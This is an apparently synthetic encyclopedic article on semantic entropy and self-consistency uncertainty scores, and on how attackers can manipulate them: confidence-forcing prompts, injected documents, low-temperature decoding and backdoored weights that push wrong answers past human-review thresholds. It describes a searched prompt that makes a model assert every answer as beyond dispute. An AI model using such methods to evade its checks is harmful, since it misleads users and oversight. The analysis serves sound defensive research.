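# Adversarial manipulation of semantic entropy and self-consistency uncertainty estimates

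## How repeated sampling becomes an uncertainty score

Large language models write fluent answers whether or not the answers are correct, so software built on them needs an estimate of how likely each answer is to be wrong. One family of methods, sampling-based estimators, asks the model the same question several times and scores uncertainty by how much the answers disagree. The best known, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. A program can use the score to decide whether to withhold an answer, warn the reader, search for more evidence or hand the question to a person.

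The score is computed from text that the model generates from its input. Anyone who can change the input, the sampling settings or the model can therefore change the score, sometimes without changing the answer the reader sees. Adversarial manipulation means doing this deliberately to make a wrong answer look certain or a right one look doubtful.

### Why one answer is not enough

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A second run on the same question can therefore produce different text. Usually only the wording changes, but sometimes the fact changes too. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Nature), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe a model that is asked "What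 is the target of Sotorasib?" (a cancer drug). It sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, a different mutation of the same protein. A reader who sees only one answer cannot tell that another run would have given a different one. Farquhar and colleagues call such errors confabulations, meaning claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed.

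The token probabilities of a single answer depend on its wording, so they can understate a model's confidence in the answer's meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that a model may divide its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital". This split counts as uncertainty at the token level, even though the model is not in doubt about the answer.

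Another option is to have the model state its confidence in words or as a number. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods of detecting false answers on 17 datasets, using AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random right one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). On Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, three methods that compare sampled answers did better than stated confidence, averaging 0.68 to 0.69 against 0.58.

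### Semantic entropy, step by step

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and the Nature paper refined it. The example below applies it to the sotorasib question, with ten samples and a threshold of 0.7 nats (the unit of entropy under natural logarithms). The counts are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

The system sends the question to the model and draws N answers, changing only the random seed between draws. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten at temperature 1. Temperature is a decoding setting that makes sampling more varied when raised, and the score is sensitive to it. They also drew one extra answer at temperature 0.1, close to the model's most probable output, and tested whether the score predicted that answer's correctness. So the answer a user reads is drawn separately from the ten used to compute its score, and something that changes those ten may not change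 the answer the user reads.

Next the system groups the answers into clusters, putting two answers together if each implies the other. An entailment model, which is either a classifier or a general-purpose language model with a suitable prompt, judges whether one text implies another. For example, "sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" implies "sotorasib targets a mutant form of KRAS", but the reverse fails because the second sentence doesn't specify the mutation, so the two answers don't match. The entailment model reads the question along with each answer, because an answer like "KRAS G12C" asserts nothing by itself. The algorithm takes the answers one at a time, compares each with one member of every existing cluster, and opens a new cluster when nothing matches. The entailment model makes mistakes, which carry over into the score.

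Each cluster then gets a share p of the samples, and the score is the entropy of those shares:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over clusters. H is 0 when all the answers fall in one cluster. With ten samples, it reaches its maximum of log 10, about 2.30, when no two answers share a cluster.

Suppose the system shows the user a wrong answer, KRAS G12D. Of the ten samples, seven also give G12D, two give G12C and one names another protein, EGFR. These three groups contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23 to the entropy, so H is 0.80. The system flags the answer because it accepts only those with H at or below 0.7.

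In the usual procedure, described by Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, a developer chooses a target, such as catching a given proportion of wrong answers, finds a threshold that meets it on a batch of questions with known answers, and keeps that threshold for new questions. Two clusters can never score above log 2, or 0.693, so a system with a threshold of 0.7 accepts an answer even when its samples split five against five. It can flag an answer only when the samples contain at least three meanings. Changing one sample can also bring the 7/2/1 case below this threshold. If one of the two G12C answers becomes G12D, the split is 8/1/1 and H is 0.64. If the EGFR answer becomes G12C instead, the split is 7/3 and H is 0.61, although the wrong answer has gained no support.

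### Weighted and discrete versions

The calculation above, called discrete semantic entropy, counts answers and needs only the model's text output. The original version of semantic entropy weights each answer by its likelihood, which requires access to token probabilities.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate semantic entropy with a question about the capital of France. A model gives "Paris" probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94. The first two strings mean the same thing, so adding their probabilities gives 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London, which lowers the entropy to 0.33.

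The likelihood of a whole sequence is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks as an answer gets longer. To adjust for this, Farquhar and colleagues average the log-probabilities over the length of the answer, though they acknowledge that this has some empirical success but little theory behind it. They sum the adjusted likelihoods within each cluster, divide by the total over all clusters so that the shares add up to one, and apply the same entropy formula. The 2023 paper instead used the plain average of the clusters' negative log-probabilities. The research group, OATML, reports in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) that the two estimates have the same expected value, but that weighting each term by its probability gave much better results.

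Farquhar and colleagues found that the discrete version performed about as well as the weighted one. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had earlier found that PaLM-540B, a large Google model, gave its own sampled solutions similar length-adjusted probabilities. This likely explains the similar performance, because weighting samples almost equally gives nearly the same result as counting them.

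The weighted score can change while all ten texts stay the same, whereas the discrete score changes only when an answer moves to a different cluster. For example, if the seven G12D answers in the 7/2/1 split had an average token probability of 0.9 and the other three 0.3 (invented numbers), the cluster shares would become 0.875, 0.083 and 0.042. H would drop from 0.80 to 0.46, which passes. An attacker whose input only makes a model's favoured wording more probable could therefore lower the weighted score but not the discrete one.

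The Nature paper's main result came from 30 combinations of model and task. The six models belonged to the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The five question sets covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google queries and school arithmetic, and the experimenters withheld the supporting passages so that the models would make more mistakes. Semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings, 0.698 for a method that has the model judge its own answer, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal states. On 150 factual claims from biographies written by GPT-4, 45 of them false, the discrete version of semantic entropy also beat two self-checking baselines.

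Those figures are now out of date. When Li and colleagues gave every sampling method the same five samples per question, semantic entropy scored between 0.59 and 0.66 on question answering across four newer models. Perplexity, which is calculated from the token probabilities of a single answer and takes almost no extra computation, scored between 0.67 and 0.76. The wording problem evidently did less damage in their tests than it did in 2024. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, measured an average of 0.71 for semantic entropy with ten samples on twelve models that take images as well as text. They also found that short answers tend to come out identical, so multiple-choice answers formed only 1.4 to 2.3 clusters on average. Under the example's threshold, most such questions could never trigger a flag.

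Implementation accounts for some of the spread in these numbers. Li and colleagues found that semantic entropy scored between 0.51 and 0.62 on mathematics, in places little better than guessing. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, got 0.871 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that makes up half of Li and colleagues' mathematics score. They clustered only the final answers, extracted from the working, and counted samples instead of weighting them. The models and sample sizes also differed, so the comparison is loose. Still, an attack result on semantic entropy means little without the score's performance before the attack, which varies widely.

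### Self-consistency confidence and SelfCheckGPT

Self-consistency began as a way to get better answers. Wang and colleagues sampled 40 step-by-step solutions to each problem from a model and took a majority vote over the final answers. On GSM8K this raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. They also noticed that the percentage of samples agreeing with the most common answer tracked accuracy closely, and suggested low agreement as a sign of low confidence. That percentage is called self-consistency confidence.

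The most common answer's share of the samples is 0.7 for the 7/2/1 split. This score ignores how the remaining samples divide, so 7/3 and 7/1/1/1 also get 0.7, though their entropies are 0.61 and 0.94, on opposite sides of the example's threshold. Computing the score also requires answers that a program can match exactly, such as numbers or option letters. Wang and colleagues noted that the approach could extend to open text given some measure of whether two answers agree. The entailment check in semantic entropy is one such measure.

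SelfCheckGPT, from Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, works on longer passages. It takes one main response, generated at temperature 0, and checks each sentence of it against 20 further responses to the same prompt, sampled at temperature 1. A sentence that the samples support scores near 0 and one that they contradict scores near 1. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of making the comparison: a similarity measure called BERTScore, automatically generated quiz questions, a simple word-frequency model built from the samples, an entailment model, and a prompt to a language model. The entailment variant averages the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence:

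S(i) = (1/N) Σ P(contradict | sentence i, sample n)

The sum runs over the N samples. In the prompting variant, a language model judges whether each sample supports the sentence. The score is the average of its answers, with yes counted as 0, no as 1 and anything else as 0.5.

They tested all five on 1,908 sentences from Wikipedia-style biographies written by GPT-3. Human annotators had marked 73 percent of the sentences as at least partly false, so random guessing would score 73.0 on the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting false sentences. The best measure based on GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 87.5, the entailment variant 92.5 and the prompting variant 93.4.

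Semantic entropy gives every answer to a question the same score, while SelfCheckGPT scores a particular sentence. Suppose ten samples split 7/2/1 among G12D, G12C and a third answer. If the user's answer is G12D, SelfCheckGPT's prompting variant should give about 0.3, because three samples fail to support it. If the user's answer is G12C, the same samples would give 0.8. Semantic entropy would be 0.80 for either answer (the match with 0.8 is a coincidence, since the two scores use different scales). An attacker can therefore try to move a SelfCheckGPT score by changing either the samples or the sentence under test.

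### False certainty and false doubt

Manipulation can give a wrong answer a low uncertainty score by suppressing disagreement among the samples, which is called false certainty. It can also cause false doubt, a high uncertainty score on a right answer, by adding disagreement or the appearance of it.

In the example, false certainty means shifting the samples from 7/2/1 to 9/1 in favor of the wrong answer, G12D, which lowers H from 0.80 to 0.33. For false doubt, suppose that the user's answer is the right one, G12C, and that all ten samples agree with it, so H is 0. If the grouping step splits these equivalent answers 5/3/2 because their phrasing and added detail differ, H rises to 1.03 even though the model's answers have not changed in substance.

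| Answer shown | How the ten samples are grouped | Semantic entropy (nats) | Self-consistency confidence | Outcome at 0.7 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (G12D) | 7/2/1 | 0.80 | 0.7 | flagged |
| Wrong (G12D), disagreement suppressed | 9/1 | 0.33 | 0.9 | accepted |
| Right (G12C) | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | accepted |
| Right (G12C), one meaning split into three | 5/3/2 | 1.03 | 0.5 | flagged |

Changing one sample is enough to get the 7/2/1 answer accepted, but getting a unanimous right answer flagged requires moving at least three of the ten samples out of the main cluster and into two or more others. This difference depends on the threshold and on how each answer's samples were clustered to begin with.

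Someone who has planted a falsehood wants false certainty, because a flag would send the answer to a person who might check it. A supplier might also want false certainty if customers judge its product by how rarely it flags an answer as uncertain. False doubt benefits anyone who gains when a correct answer goes unused, such as the seller of a drug that the answer warns against. It can also cost the system's operator money. Pishehvar and colleagues study systems that pass a question from a cheap model to an expensive one when the cheap model's samples disagree, so every false alarm adds an expensive call. Even without manipulation, these systems need a large price gap between the models to save money. Pishehvar and colleagues calculate that with ten samples per question and a tenth of the questions passed on, the large model must cost more than 11.1 times as much per answer as the small one.

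The distinction predates its use with language models. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), on classifiers and image segmentation, defines overconfidence and underconfidence attacks. Both aim to make the uncertainty estimate wrong, whether or not the prediction is right. The paper argues that underconfidence attacks matter because human operators start to disregard a system if all its outputs look unreliable. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) adds two variants. One maximises the mismatch between confidence and correctness, and the other pushes each input towards a random confidence level, which makes it harder to predict whether confidence will rise or fall.

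A low uncertainty score on a wrong answer does not prove interference, because models repeat some mistakes across nearly all samples without it. When the University of Oxford (2024) announced the Nature paper, Farquhar said the method will not catch consistent errors.

### What an attacker may control

The weakest attacker has access only to the user prompt. Bakman and colleagues put a fixed instruction, written to confuse the estimators, in front of each question and left the question and its correct answers unchanged. This is one of the few direct tests of sampling-based scores under attack so far. Work on stated confidence is further along. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested small changes to the input and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and found that both could badly distort stated confidence.

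Many systems fetch web pages or files and add them to the model's input, so an outsider can influence the model's answers without contacting the user. Text that an outsider has placed in the input is called injected context. Sampling-based estimators are vulnerable to it because the model generates all ten samples from the same document, and only the random seed differs. Repeated sampling exposes errors that come from the randomness of the draw, but a planted sentence is the same in every draw, so the errors it causes may not show up as disagreement between samples.

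Whoever runs the model or calls it through an API controls the decoding settings. At a temperature close to zero, the ten samples are nearly identical, so H falls to about 0 for any question, whether the answer is right or wrong. Most attackers will not have this access, but a careless or self-interested operator does.

An attacker has the most power when they control the model's weights, as anyone does who fine-tunes a model and passes it on. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) showed that such an attacker can train in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular pattern in the input. When the pattern was present, the model's probabilities over the options of a multiple-choice question flattened while its top choice stayed the same. Otherwise the model behaved normally. On a held-out task, the attack raised uncertainty in at least 97 percent of cases on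 each of four models. The paper measured uncertainty from the model's probabilities and drew no repeated samples. Samples drawn from a flattened distribution should vary more, so the attack would probably also raise semantic entropy falsely, but the paper did not test this.

Zeng and colleagues' attack doesn't change the answer, so accuracy checks give the same results and the attack is hard to notice. Other attacks change both the answer and the score. A forged document might instead change the answer but not the score, turning a unanimous, correct G12C into a unanimous, incorrect G12D while H stays at 0. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) distinguishes ordinary attacks, which damage the prediction, from uncertainty attacks, which damage the uncertainty measure, and credits Galil and El-Yaniv with the first uncertainty attack.

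When a forged document leads the model to give the same false answer in all ten samples, the low semantic entropy score is mathematically correct, because the answers do not vary given that input. The score still misleads a user who reads it as a sign that the answer is probably right. A better entailment model or a few more samples might blunt an attack on the measurement, but neither would help against a forged document that makes the model's answers agree.

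### What the evaluation measures can miss

Two measures besides AUROC recur in this literature. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures how well rejecting the most uncertain answers raises accuracy on the rest, with 0 for random rejection and 1 for perfect rejection. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a system reports 0.9 confidence on a group of answers and 60 percent are right, the gap for that group is 0.3. ECE can be computed directly from self-consistency confidence. Semantic entropy can exceed 1, so Seifi and colleagues first fit a conversion from scores to error probabilities, using up to 60 random questions from each of their benchmarks.

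AUROC and PRR depend only on the order of the scores, so an attack that halved every entropy would leave both unchanged. But the 7/2/1 answer would drop from 0.80 to 0.40, fall below the 0.7 threshold and be accepted, as would every other wrong answer that used to score between 0.7 and 1.4. A steady AUROC under attack shows that the scores still separate right from wrong answers as well as before, which is useful if the system resets its threshold each time. Most deployed systems keep the old threshold. For them, the more informative measure is the proportion of wrong answers that the attack moves below that threshold, or of right answers that it moves above it.

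## Wrong answers that repeat without any attacker

When all ten samples give the same wrong answer, semantic entropy is 0, as it is for ten identical right answers. Language models make such unanimous mistakes on their own. The experiments below involved no tampering, so they show how many errors semantic entropy misses before any attack.

### Why agreement cannot establish truth

For a given prompt and decoding settings, a model has a fixed probability distribution over possible answers. The samples come from that distribution, as do the token probabilities in the weighted version of semantic entropy. The calculation doesn't use the facts that make an answer true or false, such as which protein sotorasib binds in the running example.

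Suppose one model answers G12C, the right answer, nine times in ten and G12D once, while a second model does the reverse. Both have an entropy of −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.33, because swapping the cluster names doesn't change the sum, and both have a self-consistency confidence of 0.9. SelfCheckGPT's prompting variant would score each model's more frequent answer at about 0.1. Drawing a hundred samples would estimate the entropy more precisely but would not distinguish the models. A perfect entailment model would not help either, because it would find the same two clusters.

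These scores often work, so agreement among samples must usually track truth. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* names the assumption that this agreement can serve as a measure of confidence. The assumption is an empirical claim about particular models and questions. It is plausible where errors come from guessing, because a model that never learned a fact spreads its probability over several answers, while one that learned it concentrates on one. It fails where the model has learned something false, because the samples then agree on the wrong answer.

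### How often errors repeat

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) take a model's answer at temperature 0 and draw 15 more at temperature 0.5. If the first answer is wrong, they call the error self-consistent when all 15 others have the same meaning, and inconsistent when any of them differs in meaning.

Whether an error gets the label depends on these sampling settings. A model that gives a wrong answer with probability 0.9 on each draw will give it in all 15 samples about 21 percent of the time, and one that gives it with probability 0.99 will do so about 86 percent of the time. Fewer errors would probably get the label at the temperature of 1 that Farquhar and colleagues used.

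Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error on science and trivia questions for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew. Self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so, and therefore make up a larger share of the mistakes in larger models. The models date from 2024, and the trend may not extend to the strongest current ones. Tan and colleagues do not establish the cause, but they suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training.

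They then tested four kinds of detector on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: three of those nine and one Mistral model. For each model and question set, they built two test sets of equal size. The wrong answers were all inconsistent errors in one and all self-consistent errors in the other. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC over the eight combinations of model and question set.

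| Detection method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's own judgement of its answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy fails on these errors almost by definition, because Tan and colleagues sorted them by agreement among samples, which is what semantic entropy measures. An error with unanimous samples scores 0, so it ties with the unanimous right answers and scores lower than all other right answers. This pushes AUROC below 0.5.

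The other rows are more informative because the sorting doesn't guarantee their results. Token probabilities also lost most of their value. The classifier, which doesn't use repeated samples, lost between 0.06 and 0.14 but stayed well above chance, and it improved when Tan and colleagues added evidence from a second model. So the model's internal states contain some information about these errors that its answers don't.

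The table also explains how a respectable average can hide the problem. AUROC is an average over wrong answers, so if a share s of them are self-consistent, the overall figure is

AUROC = s × (AUROC on self-consistent errors) + (1 − s) × (AUROC on inconsistent errors)

provided that both comparisons use the same right answers. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.46 and 0.88 on the science questions. With a tenth of its errors self-consistent, the overall figure would be 0.84; with half, 0.67; with nine tenths, 0.50. This may be part of the reason why semantic entropy did worse on the newer models that Li and colleagues tested, although their set-up differed in other ways. It also means that anything that turns varied errors into uniform ones degrades the detector, even if the total number of errors stays the same.

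### Questions that invite a shared mistake

TruthfulQA's 817 questions target common human misconceptions, so a model trained on human text tends to learn the wrong answer along with the right one. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured semantic entropy on these questions, drawing five samples per question at temperature 0.7 and grouping them with an entailment model. Mean entropy was 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong answers.

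If one of five samples disagrees with the rest, the discrete semantic entropy is 0.50. Both means are far below that, so the samples must usually have agreed almost completely, whether the answer was right or wrong. Wrong answers scored about twice as high on average, but the two groups overlapped so much that the AUROC was only 0.58. The 0.7 threshold from the earlier example would have caught very few of the wrong answers.

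The choice of questions accounts for much of this. Cho and colleagues also asked Qwen2-7B to judge its own answers, a method that, like semantic entropy, uses only the model's output. It reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 on three ordinary question sets but 0.48 on TruthfulQA. A classifier trained on the same model's internal states reached 0.94 on TruthfulQA, though it was tested on prepared answers rather than the model's own. TruthfulQA is therefore a poor guide to average performance, but a better guide to what happens when someone picks the questions on purpose.

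### Errors that build on earlier errors

When a model writes a long answer, it generates each sentence from the text it has already written, so an early false claim can shape later ones. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had Qwen3 models write long answers on 401 topics, then used Claude with web search to split the answers into single claims and check each one. In answers that mixed true and false claims, a claim was more likely to be false if the previous one was false, by a factor of 1.08 for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and 1.71 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

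Chakrabarti scored the false claims with a version of semantic entropy adapted to single claims. An entailment model sorted 25 sampled responses to the same prompt by whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither, and the score was the entropy over these three groups. Across four models, the first false claim in a run averaged 0.26 to 0.37. The false claims that came directly after it averaged 0.17 to 0.26, which was 28 to 34 percent lower, depending on the model. There were nearly four times as many of these later claims (10,900 against 2,858).

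Chakrabarti's explanation is a more formal version of the argument about agreement and truth. Let δ be the difference between the log-probability that the model gives a token and the log-probability that a stronger reference model gives it. The average of δ² over the model's possible next tokens splits into two parts:

E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var[δ]

The first part contains the model's own entropy, since E[δ] equals the cross-entropy between the two models minus that entropy. The second part measures how unevenly the two models disagree across the possible tokens, which cannot be computed from the model's own probabilities. In the experiments, both the entropy and the uneven disagreement jumped at the start of the first false claim. The entropy lost half of its jump in less than one token, while the uneven disagreement took three to five tokens to do so. During those three to five tokens, the model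 wrote fluently and with low entropy from a false premise.

The low scores may have another cause. The 25 comparison responses are fresh answers to the original prompt, and many of them will not contain the earlier false claim, so they may not address a detail that depends on it. If none of the 25 supports or contradicts that detail, its entropy is 0, just as if all 25 had repeated it. Chakrabarti argues that SelfCheckGPT has the same problem because it relies on the same samples, but gives scores only for semantic entropy. SelfCheckGPT's prompting variant might do better, since a sample that fails to support a sentence raises that sentence's score.

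A planted document would remove that complication by putting the false premise in the prompt. Every sample would then start from that premise, and the follow-on claims could agree with one another as well as with it.

### How post-training narrows the answers

A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then put it through post-training, which usually begins with instruction tuning (training on examples of good responses) and continues with some form of preference training, which rewards the responses that people or a scoring model prefer. In the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, and the ideal result has a simple formula:

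p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Here r(y) is the reward for response y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model initially gives answer A with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4, and A's reward is higher by 1. With β = 0.5, the odds of A grow by a factor of about 7.4, so A's probability rises to 0.92 and the entropy drops from 0.67 to 0.29. If raters preferred A because it sounded clearer, the model becomes more consistent without becoming more accurate.

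Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three multiple-choice benchmarks. In all nine comparisons, the instruction-tuned version had lower entropy in its probabilities over the answer options, normalized to a 0–1 scale, than the base version.

The clearest case is Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, a broad set of academic questions with four options each. Tuning barely changed its accuracy, which went from 71.8 to 71.7 percent, but its scaled entropy fell from 0.430 to 0.131 (about 0.60 to 0.18 nats). Expected calibration error, based on the option probabilities, rose from 4.4 to 21.3 percent, and it also rose in the other eight comparisons. Some of the extra confidence was justified, since Mistral-7B gained almost 12 points of accuracy on one benchmark. But Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy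 on grade-school science questions did not change with tuning, while its stated confidence rose from 49 to 90 percent.

Proskurina and colleagues also sampled five written explanations for each chosen answer and measured how varied they were. After tuning, the explanations overlapped more with one another in every comparison, even when the researchers used only questions where both versions chose the same answer and trimmed the explanations to equal length. The variety of word pairs within the explanations rose in some comparisons and fell in others. So a tuned model may use more varied wording within an explanation while repeating more from one sample to the next, and a reader who sees varied prose could overestimate how independent the samples are.

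Those experiments did not group sampled answers by meaning, but Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, did. Liu drew ten samples from an instruction-tuned model for each of 790 TruthfulQA questions and counted how often all ten fell into a single cluster. This happened for 40 percent of the questions when Liu grouped answers by word overlap and for 79 percent when Liu used the similarity of sentence embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), so the true figure is uncertain. Semantic entropy is 0 for every single-cluster question, so its AUROC across these questions is exactly 0.5. The entropy of the token probabilities, which can vary even when the meaning doesn't, still reached an AUROC of 0.60 on them. In a separate test on 200 questions, Liu computed semantic entropy with three entailment models of different sizes and got an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.51 each time, so a larger entailment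 model did not help.

The evidence that post-training causes the collapse is good for one model and mixed for others. The base version of Qwen3-14B gave a single cluster on 1.0 percent of questions, and the tuned version did so on 28.5 percent. Part of that gap may arise because base models often keep generating text after the answer, which a grouping method may count as disagreement. The tuned Llama-3.2-3B gave a single cluster on 5.5 percent of questions, and a tuned Mistral-7B did so on 1.0 percent.

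Liu blames preference training more than instruction tuning, based on a series of models built on Mistral-7B. The rate rose from 0.0 percent for the base model to 1.5 percent after instruction tuning and 4.0 percent after direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The effect is small in absolute terms, and a second series, built on Llama-3.1-8B with a different training recipe, ended at only 0.5 percent. Developers can evidently do preference training without losing much diversity, so an operator would have to measure the rate for the particular model in use.

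Refusals are an extreme case of answers made uniform by training. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a study, designed and run almost entirely by AI agents, that tried to use semantic entropy to detect jailbreak prompts. The hypothesis was that such prompts set safety training against instruction-following, and that this conflict would produce varied answers. On Llama and Qwen models, the detector missed 85 to 98 percent of the harmful prompts, and 73 to 97 percent of the misses occurred because the models refused in the same stock phrases. The study used an embedding-based variant that was very sensitive to its settings, so the exact rates deserve little weight. The mechanism is still easy to see, because the detector relied on disagreement among answers and the models properly gave uniform refusals.

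### What an attacker needs

An attacker can create false certainty without tampering with the estimator by making one wrong answer dominant in the model's distribution. This works because the displayed answer and the ten samples used to score it both come from that distribution. Farquhar and colleagues draw the displayed answer at temperature 0.1, so it will nearly always be the dominant one.

A wrong answer needs only modest dominance to pass. With ten samples and the 0.7 threshold, eight matching answers always pass, because even the worst case, an 8/1/1 split, has an entropy of 0.64. If each draw gives the wrong answer with probability 0.8, at least eight of ten will match 68 percent of the time, and at 0.9 this rises to 93 percent. Some other splits, such as 7/3, also pass, so the real acceptance rates are higher. The attacker doesn't have to know the threshold, the number of samples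 or the entailment model, since a sufficiently dominant answer passes under any reasonable choice of the three.

The easiest way to manipulate these estimates is to steer users towards questions that the model already gets wrong every time. A person who profits from a popular misconception can do this without tampering with any part of the system.

When the model knows the right answer, post-training probably both helps and hinders the attacker. A narrow distribution centred on the truth should be harder to shift, but once an attack succeeds, few samples that disagree remain to raise the uncertainty score. None of the experiments above measured which effect is larger. Narrowing mostly hinders attacks meant to create false doubt, because the attacker must either restore disagreement that training removed or make answers that agree look different.

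## Prompts that make a model sound and sample as if certain

An attacker who wants one wrong answer to dominate the samples can start by adding text to the prompt. The attacker can make a claim about the answer, such as that a doctor has confirmed it, or add something unrelated to the subject of the question, such as a request to sound confident. Both can change how much the samples agree, because a model computes each token from all the text before it and doesn't process instructions about tone separately from the question.

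### How words about tone change the samples

In an invented example using the sotorasib question again, six of ten samples answer G12D, two answer G12C, and two contain only a remark that the target is uncertain. The two remarks form their own cluster, so H is 0.95 and the system flags the answer. An instruction to avoid hesitation would turn the remarks into guesses. If both guesses are G12D, the split becomes 8/2, H drops to 0.50, and the system no longer flags the wrong answer. If the guesses are two new proteins, the split becomes 6/2/1/1 and H rises to 1.09. The same instruction can therefore raise or lower H, depending on which guesses replace the remarks.

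Such an instruction might also make the model sample the best-known answer to a question more often, because assertive prose in the training data may often accompany that answer. None of the experiments below isolates this effect.

How certain a model sounds is separate from how consistently it answers. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) measures both. It averages the confidence a model states over five sampled answers and correlates it with the semantic entropy of the same five. Prompts can easily change stated confidence. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* tested 12 phrases that told models how confident to be, from 0 to 100 percent, and found large shifts in the numbers they gave, though some answers did not move. The phrases worked better in the user's query than in the system prompt (the operator's standing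 instructions), particularly with GPT-3.5.

Ordinary rewording does much less. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an average robustness score for stated confidence of 0.986 when only the prompt that asks for the answer changes, and 0.913 when the prompt that asks for the confidence changes. Models with up to 32 billion parameters were less robust to the second kind of change. Neither result measures agreement among samples, which needs its own test.

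### A direct test on 19 estimators

Bakman and colleagues ran the main test, which covered 19 uncertainty estimators. Seven use token probabilities, seven measure how similar the sampled outputs are, three use the model's internal states, and two ask the model about its own answer. The researchers tested the open model Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. Only 16 estimators could run on GPT-4o-mini because its internal states are not accessible. The researchers used 1,000 questions from GSM8K and the trivia set TriviaQA, and repeated every experiment five times. Estimators that need repeated samples drew five.

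They altered the input in three ways, none of which changes the correct answer:

- For chat history, they placed three earlier questions and answers before the new question, taken either from the same question set or from a different one.
- For typos, they replaced, swapped, erased or inserted a random character. A second run had two typos.
- For the adversarial condition, they placed a fixed instruction in front of every question.

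For Llama, Bakman and colleagues used an instruction to be confident, avoid hesitation and answer directly. For GPT-4o-mini, they found the instruction by automated search. In each round, they gave a language model the prompts tried so far, along with three estimators' performance and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy under each prompt, and had it propose a new one. The new prompt was meant to make the estimators less useful without changing accuracy, mainly by getting GPT-4o-mini to assert every answer with high confidence. After 15 rounds on 150 TriviaQA training questions, they kept the prompt that degraded the estimators most. It tells the model to present every answer as beyond dispute, whether or not it is accurate.

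Chat history did little or no harm to most estimators, but it did harm one that analyses the model's attention patterns. On GSM8K, earlier maths questions improved the probability-based scores for GPT-4o-mini, apparently because they served as worked examples. Most estimators also withstood one or two typos.

The confident instruction did more harm. PRR fell on various combinations of model and question set, most of all for the probability-based estimators on GPT-4o-mini. Estimators based on output agreement held up better than the rest. Bakman and colleagues present these results as bar charts without printed values, so the drops are hard to quantify. Their separate experiment on combining estimators gives a rough idea of the starting level. In that experiment, the best single estimator scored between 0.69 and 0.78 on unaltered prompts, depending on the model and question set.

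PRR depends only on the order of the scores, so the drop means that wrong answers gained confidence relative to right ones. Scores crowding near the top of the scale would explain this. An instruction to be confident can barely raise a right answer's probability of 0.95, but it can raise a wrong answer's probability of 0.60 much further. Once both are above 0.9, small differences in phrasing determine which one ranks higher.

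The confident instruction may hurt a system with a fixed threshold more than the PRR results suggest. Bakman and colleagues tested how well thresholds carry over from one question set to another, but not whether they still work when the confident instruction is added.

The agreement-based estimators' better results are more impressive because the search partly targeted them. Two of the three estimators that guided it, eccentricity and kernel language entropy, compare sampled outputs, and the third averages the token log-probabilities of one answer. However, 15 rounds on 150 trivia questions is a small search compared with constrained optimisation, and a determined attacker could run a longer one. The brief also asked for low confidence in right answers, but its main tactic was to raise confidence in every answer, and the winning prompt does the same. The experiment therefore doesn't show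 how the estimators perform when an instruction makes samples disagree even though the model's answer is right, which is where agreement-based estimators seem most vulnerable.

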